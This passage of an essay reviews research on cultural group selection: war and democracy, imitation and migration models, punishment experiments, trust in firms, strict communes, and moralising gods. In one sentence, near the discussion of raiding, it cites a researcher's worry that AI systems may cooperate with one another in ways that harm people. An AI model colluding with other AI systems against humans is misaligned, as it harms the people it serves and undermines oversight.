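In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam examined wars since 1816. Democracies won 93% of the wars they started, compared with 60% for dictatorships. When attacked, democracies won 63% and dictatorships 34%. Reiter and Stam argue that democracies win more often because leaders who answer to voters choose their wars more carefully, and because soldiers from democracies fight more effectively, even after accounting for wealth and other measures of power. They suggest that soldiers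 fight better for a government whose policies they consider legitimate.

Michael Desch replied the same year in *Democracy and Victory: Why Regime Type Hardly Matters*. He went through the wars one by one and argued that most were not fair tests. In some, a powerful democracy fought a far weaker opponent. In others, democracies fought alongside dictatorships, as in the Second World War, when the Soviet Union did much of the fighting against Germany. Some states also fought harder because they had more at stake. After accounting for these differences, he found that the type of government had little effect compared with military power. Alexander Downes later found that the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant when he included draws and separated states that joined a war late from those attacked at the start.

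The democratic record consists of fewer than forty outcomes, so reclassifying a few wars can change the result. Desch's objection about power weakens the claim that democracies fight better than equally strong rivals. It is not decisive by itself, because democratic institutions may help a country grow rich, just as bridewealth may have helped the Nuer grow numerous.

The idea that democracies choose their wars well is more plausible, and it suggests a different advantage from the one Darwin described. A state that avoids wars it would lose will keep its institutions for longer, even if its soldiers are no braver than anyone else's. If so, the 93% figure partly measures caution, and it is weak evidence of how a democracy would do against a stronger enemy that attacked it.

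Victory has sometimes spread democracy directly. After 1945, the Western Allies occupied West Germany and Japan and oversaw the writing of new constitutions. But many other countries, including most of those in eastern Europe after 1989, became democratic without losing a war to a democracy. Conquest can therefore explain only part of the spread of democracy over the past two centuries.

### A slow process and fast-changing norms

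An estimate of 500 to 1,000 years fits the gradual growth of human societies over the past ten thousand years, but not norms that change within a generation. Smith cites research in which cooperation among foragers changed that quickly. Food-sharing customs also show little tendency to follow lines of descent. The fishers of Alanya replaced a failing system in only about ten years. At the rates of extinction in New Guinea, war would eliminate roughly one clan in fourteen in a decade.

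Conquest can work faster when one side is much stronger. The Nuer expanded fourfold within about three generations, and the Mongols took much of Eurasia in less than a century. But rapid conquest is a crude way to select between rules, because the victors bring their language, religion, marriage customs and weapons all at once. A harmful custom can spread together with the one that led to victory. Sorting the useful from the harmful would take many more contests between groups that differ in one custom and not the other. For the same reason, historians struggle to say which of a conqueror's customs mattered.

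War may therefore have contributed to broad, durable features of societies, such as their size or their habit of punishing deserters, which had thousands of years to spread. But it works too slowly to explain why a village starts sharing its catch more equally after a few bad seasons. Defenders of cultural group selection can point to copying and migration, which spread customs much faster than conquest, but Smith doubts that even these explain why cooperation follows short-term changes in local conditions so closely.

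## Copying and joining successful groups

People often adopt a neighbour's rules without being conquered. Between 1871 and 1873, Japan's new government sent many of its leading officials around America and Europe to study how richer countries governed themselves, and its constitution of 1889 drew heavily on Prussia's. Other people leave home and join a group that is doing better. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled imitation in 2002 and migration in 2009. Both processes can spread a successful group's rules faster than war can, because neither requires a group to be destroyed first.

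### How a rule spreads by imitation

Boyd and Richerson's 2002 paper, *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, starts from a standard model in which people tend to copy more successful people. They then let people in the model observe neighbouring groups as well as their own.

Two hypothetical villages have the same costs and benefits as in the earlier example, and each fines rule-breakers an amount equal to twice the share of villagers who follow the rule. In one village everyone follows the rule and earns 14, while in the other nobody does and everyone earns 10. Neither village will change by itself, because a lone rule-breaker in the first would earn about 13 and a lone follower in the second about 9.

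Suppose that once a year each villager compares earnings with someone else, and that 5% of the poorer villagers' comparisons are with people in the richer village. The chance of copying the other person is 50% if they earn the same, and rises or falls by 10 percentage points for each unit of difference. A rule-breaker who meets a richer villager earning 14 therefore copies him 90% of the time. The new follower then earns only about 9, so comparisons within the poorer village favour dropping the rule, but comparisons with the richer village keep producing new followers. If the richer village keeps its rule throughout, half of the poorer village follows the rule after about 30 years. From then on the fine exceeds the burden of obeying, so comparisons within the village favour the rule too, and nine tenths of the village follows it by year 47, compared with the estimate of 500 to 1,000 years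 for war in New Guinea.

The result depends on how much contact people have with the successful group. If only 2% of comparisons are with the richer village, the rule stops spreading once about 11% of the poorer village follows it. The rule also stalls if villagers divide their comparisons among too many villages. Someone who makes 5% of her comparisons with outsiders, but divides them among ten villages, only one of which has the rule, will seldom see it working.

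In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, Collins asks whether this is really group selection, since a trait that spreads within its new group would seem to need an individual advantage there. In the example, the rule has that advantage only after half the village has adopted it. Until then, followers are worse off, but people adopt the rule anyway because they judge it by how followers fare in the rich village. The model therefore works best when people learn rather carelessly, since villagers who also watched what happened to the first followers at home would be slower to copy them.

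For copying to spread a successful group's norms, the group must also enforce them. Without fines, its free riders earn the most, so an outsider who copies the most successful person would copy a free rider.

Imitation has one clear advantage over conquest as a way of selecting rules, because people can copy each rule separately. Boyd and Richerson found that useful norms from different populations can combine in one group, as when a village adopts one neighbour's court and another's rota for sharing water. But successful rules need not be fair. Henrich and Boyd (2008) modelled people who imitate the successful and found that groups with certain kinds of unequal exchange may outcompete egalitarian ones.

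### When outsiders cannot see or try a rule

People can see that a group is successful before they understand why. If they can't tell which of its habits produced its success, they will copy some useless ones and miss some useful ones. Japan's leaders, for example, copied foreign courts and armies, but in the 1880s they also held Western-style balls in a hall built for the purpose.

Rules whose benefits arrive late are especially hard to judge. Collins describes Boyd and Richerson's example of norms about drinking. Drinking does harm in the long run, but some people drink because they give little weight to the future. A newcomer to a sober village would miss the pleasure of drinking at once but notice the better health only after years.

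Even simple and profitable practices can fail to spread. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues gave free management advice to randomly chosen textile plants in India. The consultants taught routines such as recording defects and tracking stock, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners had not adopted these routines before because they had never heard of them or doubted they would be profitable. We should expect useful social rules to spread even less reliably, because a factory owner can try a new routine alone, but no one can try a court or a system of fines alone.

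### Moving to the better group

People who move to a successful group don't have to know why it succeeds. Sjödin and Brännström trace the idea to the economist Charles Tiebout, who suggested in 1956 that people could solve the free-rider problem in local government by moving between communities. In *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?*, Hawks summarises Richerson and Boyd's broader claim that people move to societies with a more attractive way of life, and that this migration spreads institutions that promote efficiency, order and equality.

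Suppose the two villages have 100 people each, and every year 10% of the poorer village moves to the richer one while 2% moves the other way. After the first year the richer village has 108 people, including 10 newcomers who have never followed its rule. Followers still make up 91% and earn more than rule-breakers, so the newcomers have good reason to conform. If they do, the richer village has 148 people after ten years and eventually levels off at about 167. The poorer village never disappears, because a few people keep moving there.

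This matches a general result of the 2009 model. When local pressure is strong enough to keep groups different, the rules that make a society attractive become the most common, but they don't eliminate the others. When migration is stronger, the outcome also depends on how large each group was at the start.

The rule is at risk if newcomers arrive faster than they learn it. If more than 100 of them joined the 100 original villagers at once, followers would be in the minority, the fine would no longer outweigh the burden of obeying, and the rule would collapse. If the fine were weaker, at only 1.25 times the share of followers, just 25 newcomers would bring the village to the tipping point. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model, in which copying successful people preserves cooperation despite migration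 only when sanctions are strong. In the same model, newcomers who mix mainly with people like themselves adopt local ways more slowly.

Attractive groups may therefore have to limit entry or teach newcomers quickly, as many recruiting religious communities do. The model also assumes that people are free to leave and that they move because of the rules, but real migrants may be looking for farmland, relatives or a mild climate.

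### Choosing a group with punishment

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested in 2006 whether people would choose to join a group with sanctions. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment and its sequels. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between two groups. Both groups had a common project, and each member could contribute up to 20 units to it. A member earned 52 units if everyone contributed everything and nobody used sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed. In the group with sanctions, members could also spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone or to give someone 1. After every round, all participants learned what each person in both groups had contributed and earned.

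| | Group with sanctions | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants choosing it, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution, first round (of 20) | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Participants choosing it, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, last round (of 20) | 19.4 | 0 |

Most participants avoided the group with sanctions at first, and its early members did worse because they punished so much. Free riders earned 30.2 there and 49.7 in the group without sanctions. In the second round, more people became free riders in the group without sanctions, as we would expect if they were copying the highest earners. But as free riders multiplied, there were fewer contributions for them to benefit from. From the fifth round, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the group without, and people began to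 join them.

About 80% of people raised their contributions as soon as they joined the group with sanctions, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Of those who moved the other way, 71% cut their contributions. This is strong evidence that the rules affected conduct, because the same people behaved differently under each set. It also supports the assumption that newcomers adapt quickly, at least where punishment is immediate.

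Nearly 63% of those who joined also began punishing at once, although they could have left this to other members. Gürerk regards this as conformity to the group's norm, but self-interest may explain some of it, because participants stayed in the same population for 30 rounds. In a group of ten, a free rider who starts contributing everything adds 3.2 units per round to each member's earnings, which can soon repay the person who punished him. By the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who did not.

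In a follow-up experiment, a group whose members could only punish did as well as the original group, while cooperation declined in a group whose members could only reward. In another follow-up, participants who first saw the results of an earlier session were less reluctant to join the group with punishment. They reached full cooperation sooner and punished less along the way, so knowing a group's record helps its rules spread.

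The experiment shows that people can come to prefer enforced rules after seeing both alternatives, but its conditions were unusually favourable. Moving was free, neither group could turn anyone away, and everybody's earnings were public. The result also depended on the early members punishing mainly low contributors. In the study of sixteen cities, the power to punish did not raise contributions in Athens, so the group with sanctions might never have recovered from its early losses there.

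### Competition between firms and trust

Researchers can observe competition between groups today by studying firms, which hire and lose members, copy one another and go bankrupt much more often than peoples or states disappear. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, reason that a firm under strong competition can't survive much free riding, so its workers should see more cooperation and come to trust people more. They measured trust by asking people whether most others can be trusted.

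Francois and colleagues first draw on a 2004 survey of 614 American workers. They measured competition by the share of an industry's sales made outside its 50 largest firms, which was 87% for used-car dealers and 1.2% for one branch of chocolate-making. An increase of 10 percentage points in this share was associated with an increase of 1.9 points in the proportion of workers who trusted others. By that estimate, workers at used-car dealers would be about 16 points more likely to trust others than workers in that branch of chocolate-making. Other differences between industries could explain the pattern, although it held after controls for income, education, job security and workplace size.

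Bank deregulation provides a better test. From the 1970s, American states lifted restrictions on out-of-state banks at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and more closed. Trust had not been rising faster in these states before the reform, and it hardly changed for the first three years afterward, but then it began to rise. Francois and colleagues estimate that the share of people who trust others rose by 1.6 percentage points for every year after the reform, after allowing for nationwide changes and each state's own trend.

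The timing makes it unlikely that rising trust caused the reforms. But besides increasing competition, cheaper credit can create jobs and raise incomes, and people who feel secure may find it easier to trust. The effect also seems too large to last, since it would add 16 points in a decade. In banking, the industry the reforms affected most directly, trust seems to have fallen instead. Limbach, Rau and Schürmann, in *The Decline of Trust Across the U.S. Finance Industry*, found a significant fall in trust among finance professionals between 1978 and 2016.

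Francois and colleagues tested whether the workplace was responsible by following German workers surveyed in 2003, 2008 and 2013. On average, workers' trust rose when they moved to a more competitive industry and fell when they moved to a less competitive one. A rise of 0.1 on the competition index was associated with an increase of about 4.5 percentage points in trust. Workers who stayed in the same industry showed almost no change. Reverse causation does not easily explain the result, because rising trust did not predict a later move to a more competitive industry. Nor does higher pay, because workers who moved to more competitive industries did not earn more. However, people choose when to change jobs, and a new job differs from the old one in many ways.

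The last piece of evidence is a laboratory game in Paris. Players met a new partner in each of 19 rounds and received €10 to keep or contribute. Every euro contributed returned 75 cents to both players. In the competitive version, a pair received this return only if it contributed at least as much as a rival pair. Without rivals, the median contribution fell from about €2 to well below €1. With rivals, the median started just below €5 and stayed above €6 for most of the game. Afterwards, 67% of those who had faced rivals said people can be trusted, compared with 51% of the others.

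The extra trust came from what players learned about people in general. A rival's high contribution could reduce a player's earnings, while a partner's raised them, yet both increased trust by the same amount. Since the survey measured trust in people in general, competition between groups need not make people suspicious of everyone outside their own group.

However, no losing pair in this game copied a winning one, and no winning pair grew. The players responded to a new incentive, because a player who holds back may lose the whole return when a rival contributes heavily. The evidence from German workers likewise shows that conditions in an industry affect people's attitudes, but not that firms with better norms displaced the rest. Francois and colleagues have good evidence that competition can raise trust, but much weaker evidence that it does so through selection between firms.

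Other research suggests the effect depends on the kind of competition. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* found that rivalry between groups greatly increased cooperation and raised average earnings, which punishment often fails to do because of the losses it causes. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* reviews evidence that competition among sellers makes them more trustworthy when buyers can learn about their past behavior, but also evidence that markets can crowd out moral concerns.

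### Whether honest firms do better

If selection between firms favours good norms, firms that have them should perform better. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales examined this in *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015). They found no clear connection between performance and the values that large American companies advertise on their websites. But companies whose employees considered their managers honest and true to their word tended to be more productive, more profitable and more attractive to job applicants.

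This fits the theory, but success may also make managers more honest. A manager whose firm is making money can afford to keep promises about pay and jobs, while one who faces bankruptcy may have to break them. Employees may also think better of their managers simply because the firm is doing well.

Evidence about timing helps a little. *Determinants of Trust* cites research in which firms whose chief executives were one standard deviation more trusting went on to produce 6% more patents. Alex Edmans found in 2011 that shares in the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America" had earned about 3.5% a year more than their risk would predict. Because share prices already reflect a company's known success, past success is less likely to explain later gains. But good workplaces are not the same as honest ones, and a capable board might both choose trusting executives and invest more in research.

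The Indian textile experiment avoids this problem because researchers chose at random which plants received help. It shows that changing a firm's routines can raise its productivity, but those routines concerned defects and stock, not honesty. Nobody has randomly assigned honesty to firms, so the claim that integrity causes success remains plausible but unproven.

### When the most successful member is a free rider

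Copying success helps good rules spread between groups, but it can destroy cooperation inside them. In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and two colleagues varied what players in a common-project game could learn about one another. Information about others never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. Cooperation was lowest when players could see how the most successful players behaved, because they preferred to copy those players, who contributed less. In every version with such information, the median contribution fell below 3 units out of 20 by the final round, and in five of the eight versions designed to test social learning it reached zero.

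In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) had participants play several games in which they could pay to see either what everyone in their group had done or what some of the others had earned. A month later, the researchers grouped together people who tended to look at the same kind of information. In the first round, 36% of those who watched the majority's choices cooperated, as did 35% of those who watched earnings. Over 20 rounds, though, the groups that watched the majority cooperated considerably more and earned more.

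Among those who watched the majority, cooperators were more likely to continue if they saw others cooperating, but free riders were equally likely to switch however many cooperators they saw. The result is still awkward for the theory, because in the theory, copying high earners spreads good rules from one group to another.

It is unclear how well these experiments reflect ordinary life. Watson, in *Social learning and cooperative behaviour*, also found that people copy high earners more than they copy the majority or people with prestige, but that social learning of any kind mattered little compared with other influences. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, attribute the usual decline in contributions mainly to players learning how to earn more for themselves. Outside the laboratory,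 Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. Each group of borrowers lost access to future credit if it did not repay its shared loan in full. Cooperation declined there too, but an important cause was behaviour that departed from rational self-interest.

In Gürerk's experiment, copying high earners first drew people toward free riding, because free riders earned the most, and later toward the group with sanctions, because its members had come to earn the most. If a group's rules let free riders earn more than its other members, the members will learn to free ride before outsiders can learn anything useful from the group.

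Many firms make this problem worse by rewarding people for outperforming their colleagues. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1994 that selection among individuals, and among small groups of coworkers, undermines selection between firms. A manager may win promotion by taking credit for others' work or by hiding problems until she has moved to another job. If enough managers do this, the firm suffers, but by then they may have built their careers, and younger colleagues have learned from their example.

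A prize for outdoing colleagues raises the threshold for cooperation, whereas a fine lowers it. If helping colleagues makes a person lose a prize worth *r* on average, cooperation requires *b* × F_ST > *c* + *r*. With a benefit *b* of 5 and a cost *c* of 1, a prize worth 1 doubles the F_ST that cooperation needs, from 0.2 to 0.4.

In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, Liu, Lin and Xin (2014) had people who knew one another play a game in which one player could entrust money to another, who decided how much to return. Players who competed with members of their own group were less trustworthy than players who competed with other groups or did not compete at all. Microsoft created similar competition within teams by making managers grade employees against their teammates, so that even a strong team had to have some low scorers. Former employees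 told the journalist Kurt Eichenwald in 2012 that good engineers avoided working together for this reason. The company dropped the system the following year.

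## Strict religions and communes

Congregations and communes find it harder to deal with free riders than a firm, which can dismiss a worker who takes credit for others' work, because they depend on things like enthusiasm that are hard to measure. Yet some groups with strange and demanding rules have lasted for centuries. Historians know roughly when hundreds of American communes began and ended, and what many of them required of their members. These records are the closest we have to a direct test of whether groups with more rules last longer.

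### How a useless rule can help

In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that seemingly pointless religious rules, such as those that require odd clothing or ban certain foods, make life outside the group less rewarding. This discourages half-hearted people from joining and leads members to spend more of their time with the group.

Suppose everyone has ten free hours a week, and an hour outside the group is worth 1 unit. An hour with the group is worth a quarter of a unit for each hour the average member attends, so it is worth more when other members are keen. Committed people attend eight hours, while half-hearted people attend two because any more would bore them.

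If all members are committed, an hour with the group is worth 2 units and each member ends up with 18. A half-hearted person would get about 12 by joining and 10 by staying away, so he joins. Once half the members are like him, average attendance falls to five hours, an hour is worth only 1.25 units, and a committed member ends up with 12.

Now suppose the group makes its members wear clothes that strangers mock, which lowers the value of an hour spent outside the group to 0.7. A half-hearted person would get at most 9.6 by joining, so he doesn't join. Each committed member loses 0.6 but ends up with 17.4 instead of 12. The rule works because it is hardest on those who spend the most time outside the group. A harsher rule would only hurt the committed members, since this one already keeps everyone else out. Sosis (2003) similarly modelled how burdensome a ritual must be to deter free riders.

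An entrance fee of slightly more than 2 units would also keep the half-hearted out, and the group could spend the money. Carvalho (2018), in *Religious Clubs*, replies that religious groups often have taboos against financial incentives and can't monitor members well enough to use ordinary punishments. In his example of a group with no barrier, students in San Francisco offered one another free food, clothing and medical care in the summer of 1967. The next year, people with no interest in the movement's ideals came for the free goods, and the movement collapsed.

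Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, tested the idea in a non-religious laboratory game. Each of 120 students had ten tokens to keep or contribute to a group of four, and each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member. Before playing, students chose how much to reduce the value of each token they kept, from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.55, and nobody received the lost value. The researchers then grouped students who had chosen similar reductions.

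Free riders made up 9.1% of the members of groups that accepted more than the minimum reduction and 40.6% of the members of other groups. In the first round with this choice, students in the strictest groups contributed an average of 7.0 tokens, compared with 1.9 in the least strict. The researchers randomly assigned another 40 students to groups. Those in strict groups contributed only 4.1 tokens, so much of the strict groups' success came from who had joined them. Those in the least strict groups contributed 4.5, so strictness by itself did not raise contributions in that round, although it seemed to in a later one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that strict rules screen out free riders than that they make people more committed.

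Strict groups also gained partly at the expense of others. Across all the groups, students who chose their own groups contributed about 3.0 tokens each in that round, while students assigned at random contributed about 3.8. The comparison is rough, because a larger share of the random groups were strict. But it is consistent with screening, which should bring cooperators together without creating more of them. This raises F_ST and can help strict groups outcompete others, but the people they turn away remain in the population.

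### Communes in nineteenth-century America

Sosis, an anthropologist, compared 88 religious and 112 secular communes from nineteenth-century America in *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000). The religious communes lasted an average of 25.3 years and the secular ones 6.4, according to David Sloan Wilson's *My Spiritual Journey Part 5* (2015). Communes that followed the social theorist Robert Owen lasted an average of only 2.1 years, and those that followed another social theorist, Charles Fourier, only 3.2.

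Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, then asked whether the sacrifices communes demanded of their members explained the difference. They found enough information on 83 communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, to count the restrictions and rituals each imposed. These included rules about food, property, clothing, sex, control over children and contact with outsiders. Religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, after allowing for size, income and year of founding, but the number of demands made no difference to how long secular communes lasted.

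The result for secular communes is a problem for Iannaccone's explanation. Strangers will mock a socialist's odd clothes as readily as a believer's, so if strict rules worked only by screening members, they should have helped both kinds of commune. Religious belief must have added something. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued that members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad harvest doesn't prove them wrong, while members of a secular commune expect a better life on earth and can see when it fails to arrive. Henrich argues in *Evolution of costly displays* that people are more likely to adopt a belief when they see others make sacrifices for it. A child who sees adults go hungry for their god, for example, has good reason to think they really believe in him.

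The link between rules and survival may also have other explanations. Many secular communes failed so quickly, often because of debt or poor land, that their rules had little time to matter. Among religious communes, survival could have led to more rules, since a commune that lasts fifty years has more time to add them than one that fails after five.

### Modern communes and kibbutzim

The pattern is weaker among recent communes. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, traced 454 American communes from 1995 to 2000. Of the religious communes, 86% survived, compared with 78% of the others. But after the researchers accounted for age, size, land ownership and other differences, being religious, sharing income and charging a fee to join had no significant effect on survival. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving of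 those that didn't.

The study by Bader and colleagues is a useful correction to earlier ones, most of which simply compared religious communes with secular ones, but it is weak evidence against strictness. Its main analysis included only 233 communes. Religious communes still had about one and a half times the estimated odds of surviving, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Accounting for age may also hide part of the benefit, because if strict rules help communes last, strict communes will tend to be older. The directories used in the study also left out Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which are among the strictest communities in the country.

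Demanding rules also differ in whom they drive away. Clothing that outsiders mock deters people who spend most of their time outside the group, while equal sharing of income is hardest on those who could earn the most elsewhere. The best-known example of income sharing is Israel's kibbutzim, collective settlements that date from 1910. For decades, most of them gave members a roughly equal share regardless of their work. *The Limits of Equality* (2008), Ran Abramitzky's study of linked census records from 1983 and 1995, found that more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave.

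Many skilled kibbutz members stayed for ideological reasons, or because leaving meant giving up their share of the common property. That share was worth much less after a financial crisis in the 1980s put many kibbutzim deep in debt. From the late 1990s, most kibbutzim began to pay members at least partly according to their work, though richer and more ideological ones tended to keep more equality. Almost all kibbutzim survived, but most did so by weakening their best-known rule, equal sharing, so counting only surviving groups would miss the norm's failure.

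The few religious kibbutzim came through the debt crisis better than most kibbutzim. In an experiment where pairs of members drew money from a shared fund, men from religious kibbutzim took less than women from the same communities. Religious law expects men, but not women, to pray together every day. The difference suggests that shared ritual encourages cooperation even among people with the same beliefs, although cooperative men may also attend prayers more often.

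How strict a group should be depends partly on what it needs from its members. Carvalho describes a model in which groups demand time and odd behaviour when outside wages are low, but relax when wages are high because members' money becomes more valuable than their time. Von der Ruhr and Daniels (2012), in *Examining megachurch growth*, found that megachurches ask little of newcomers and raise their expectations once people feel they fit in. These churches let newcomers free ride for a while in the hope of changing them, rather than screening them at entry.

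### Growth by birth

A group can last long without spreading. The Shakers, who banned sex, have survived for more than two centuries, but their numbers have fallen from several thousand to a handful. The Hutterites, who have shared property for most of their history since the sixteenth century, had many children. Between 1880 and 1950 their population in North America grew from 443 to 8,542, doubling about every 16 years, with very few converts. Women who completed their families in that period had an average of about ten children, though families have since become much smaller.

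When a Hutterite colony reaches roughly 150 people, it buys land and builds a second colony. Members divide into two lists and draw lots to decide which half will move. Few human groups come closer to reproducing in the literal sense that Steven Pinker thinks group selection requires. The daughter colony inherits its parent's rules, and drawing lots prevents the most committed members from leaving the others behind.

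The Amish, a related Christian group that limits the use of modern technology, have grown from a few thousand in 1900 to more than 400,000 while accepting few converts. Their families often have about six children, and roughly 85% of the children stay, so each generation is about two and a half times as large as the one before. If half the children left, the next generation would still be one and a half times as large. A church whose families have two children would shrink if any of the children left. The Amish therefore owe their growth as much to large families as to keeping their children in the group.

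Strict rules can't work quite as Iannaccone described when nearly all members are born into the group. Dilmaghani (2017) argues that in such groups, strict demands affect how long members stay attached to the religion, rather than screening out free riders. Rules also make it harder to leave. Amish children usually finish school at about fourteen, and the community may shun baptised adults who leave. A high retention rate therefore shows that the rules keep people in, but not that members would choose the same life if leaving were easy.

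During the twentieth century, conservative Protestant churches in the United States gained ground on more liberal ones. Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde estimated in 2001 that differences in childbearing also accounted for about three quarters of this shift, which people often credit to strictness. A norm that encourages large families can still benefit a group in the evolutionary sense, but this advantage differs from having fewer free riders.

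Earlier growth owed more to conversion. *Extremism and the Economics of Religion* (Iannaccone, 2012) reports that Methodists and Baptists rose from 19% to 55% of American religious adherents between 1776 and 1850, while Episcopalians, Congregationalists and Presbyterians fell from 55% to 19%. The growing churches demanded more of their members, but they also faced rivals used to state support, and their preachers needed less formal education and could follow settlers west.

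### Gods who punish

Large societies can't watch their members the way small communities can. In *The Cultural Evolution of Prosocial Religions* (2016), Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues argued that belief in powerful gods who punish wrongdoing helped solve this problem. A merchant who thinks a god is watching has a reason to deal honestly with a stranger even when no one else can see him. The belief also reduces the second-order free-rider problem, because people don't have to do all the punishing themselves. Norenzayan and his colleagues proposed that groups with such beliefs and the rituals that support them grew larger, won more conflicts and attracted more converts.

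Some evidence from living people fits this account. In 2016, Benjamin Purzycki and his colleagues had 591 people in eight communities around the world secretly divide coins between distant strangers of the same religion and either themselves or their neighbours. Those who thought their god knew more and punished more gave more to the strangers. This correlation doesn't show that the belief caused the generosity or helped any society to expand.

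Harvey Whitehouse and his colleagues tested the historical claim in *Nature* in 2019. They compared 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years, using Seshat, the database also used in Turchin's study of war and farming. They concluded that moralising gods usually appeared after societies had become large and complex, often with more than a million people. If so, these gods could not have caused the initial growth.

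Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that the database had no information about moralising gods for about three fifths of the cases in the analysis. The 2019 paper had treated these gaps as evidence that the gods were absent. Small early societies often had no writing and left little evidence of their beliefs, so this would make moralising gods appear late even if people had believed in them for centuries. When Beheim's group treated the gaps as unknown, the original conclusion no longer held. Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in 2021. Salvo's *Angry Gods* quotes Beheim as objecting less to the conclusion than to the lack of transparency about missing data.

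The original team still defends its conclusion. Beheim's group had allowed for the possibility that beliefs were older than their first record. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* replies that this can't apply in 6 of the 12 regions in the reanalysis, because historical records show that already complex neighbours brought moralising gods there. Those regions are in modern Pakistan, Uzbekistan, India, Mali, Mongolia and Japan. In *Testing the Big Gods Hypothesis with Global Historical Data*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues later expanded and corrected the data and reported that their main findings had not changed significantly.

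The reply about the six regions is persuasive on timing, but it also offers some support for Norenzayan's side. If complex societies with moralising gods kept expanding into their neighbours' land, that is roughly what his theory predicts for the later stages of growth. Such expansion does not show that the gods helped, because these societies also had larger armies and more food.

In 2015, Joseph Watts and his colleagues used language family trees to study 96 Austronesian cultures. They found that belief in some kind of supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity, while belief in a supreme moralising god did not. Belief in ancestral spirits who punish broken taboos may therefore have helped societies grow before they believed in a supreme god.

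A perfect chronology would not settle the main question, which is whether belief in moralising gods helped societies outlast their rivals. Such belief might have helped even if it appeared only after societies became large. As with the rules of states at war, testing this would require comparing equally strong societies with different beliefs.

### Missing groups and protective states

Missing records could also mislead people who study communes. Imagine 100 strict communes, of which 80 collapse after one year and 20 last for 25 years, and 100 relaxed communes that each last for six years. The strict communes last an average of 5.8 years, slightly less than the relaxed ones. But if the 80 failures left no records, a historian would conclude that strict communes last about four times as long.

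The real bias is probably much smaller, because Sosis's list includes many communes that failed quickly. The list would exaggerate the benefit of strictness only if failed strict communes were more likely to go unrecorded than failed relaxed ones. That is possible, since followers of Owen and Fourier wrote a lot about their experiments, while a small sect that broke up after one winter might leave no records. The modern study has a similar gap, because Bader and colleagues dropped 96 communes they couldn't trace. If all 96 had dissolved, the failure rate would rise from 19% to 33%.

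Strict groups can also fail disastrously. The Peoples Temple took its members' property, controlled their family lives and punished dissent. More than 900 people died at its settlement in Guyana in 1978, most of them poisoned on the orders of their leader, Jim Jones. Commitment helps a group carry out whatever its rules or leaders demand, as the 1992 model of punishment would suggest.

The strict groups that have done best in North America also depend on the state for protection. The Amish and Hutterites refuse to fight, so others must keep invaders and robbers away. Congress also exempted the Amish from Social Security taxes in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Iannaccone notes that strict sects in countries with religious freedom are usually peaceful and tolerant, and argues that religious violence tends to arise where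 governments favour one faith and suppress others.

The Hutterites' history shows how much this protection matters. In the late sixteenth century they prospered in Moravia under sympathetic nobles, and may have numbered 20,000 or more. The authorities expelled them in 1622, during the Thirty Years' War, and persecution continued in the lands they fled to. By 1767, fewer than a hundred people remained in the group that carried on the tradition. Their descendants kept much the same rules and multiplied after reaching the United States in the 1870s. During the First World War, the American army imprisoned Hutterite men who refused to serve, and two of them died. Nearly all the colonies then moved to Canada, which had promised to exempt them from military service.

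## Rules among insiders and restraint toward outsiders

The Hutterites restrained how they treated outsiders as well as one another, and persecution nearly wiped them out. Other groups restrain only how members treat one another. The Turkana, for example, condemn raids on fellow Turkana but praise raids on other peoples. Competition between groups favours whatever helps a group win, which can include cruelty to its rivals.

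Suppose two groups of equal size each have an average fitness of 10. If one adopts a rule that lowers each member's fitness by 1 but raises it by 3 through a larger harvest, its average rises to 12 and its neighbour's stays at 10. If it instead adopts a rule of raiding that lowers each member's fitness by 1 but takes 3 per head from the neighbour, its average also rises to 12, but the neighbour's falls to 7. The group would make up 55% of the next generation with the harvest rule and 63% with the raiding rule. Selection between groups depends on relative fitness, so it favours raiding more strongly, even though raiding lowers the groups' combined fitness. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has raised a similar worry about AI systems that cooperate with one another in ways that harm people.

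### How altruism and hostility can rise together

Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled this problem in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). Each person in their simulation either helps the group or does not, and is either hostile to outsiders ("parochial") or tolerant of them.

| Type | Inside the group | Toward other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Contributes | Hostile, and fights |
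| Tolerant altruist | Contributes | Trades, and does not fight |
| Parochial non-altruist | Contributes nothing | Hostile, but leaves the fighting to others |
| Tolerant non-altruist | Contributes nothing | Trades, and does not fight |

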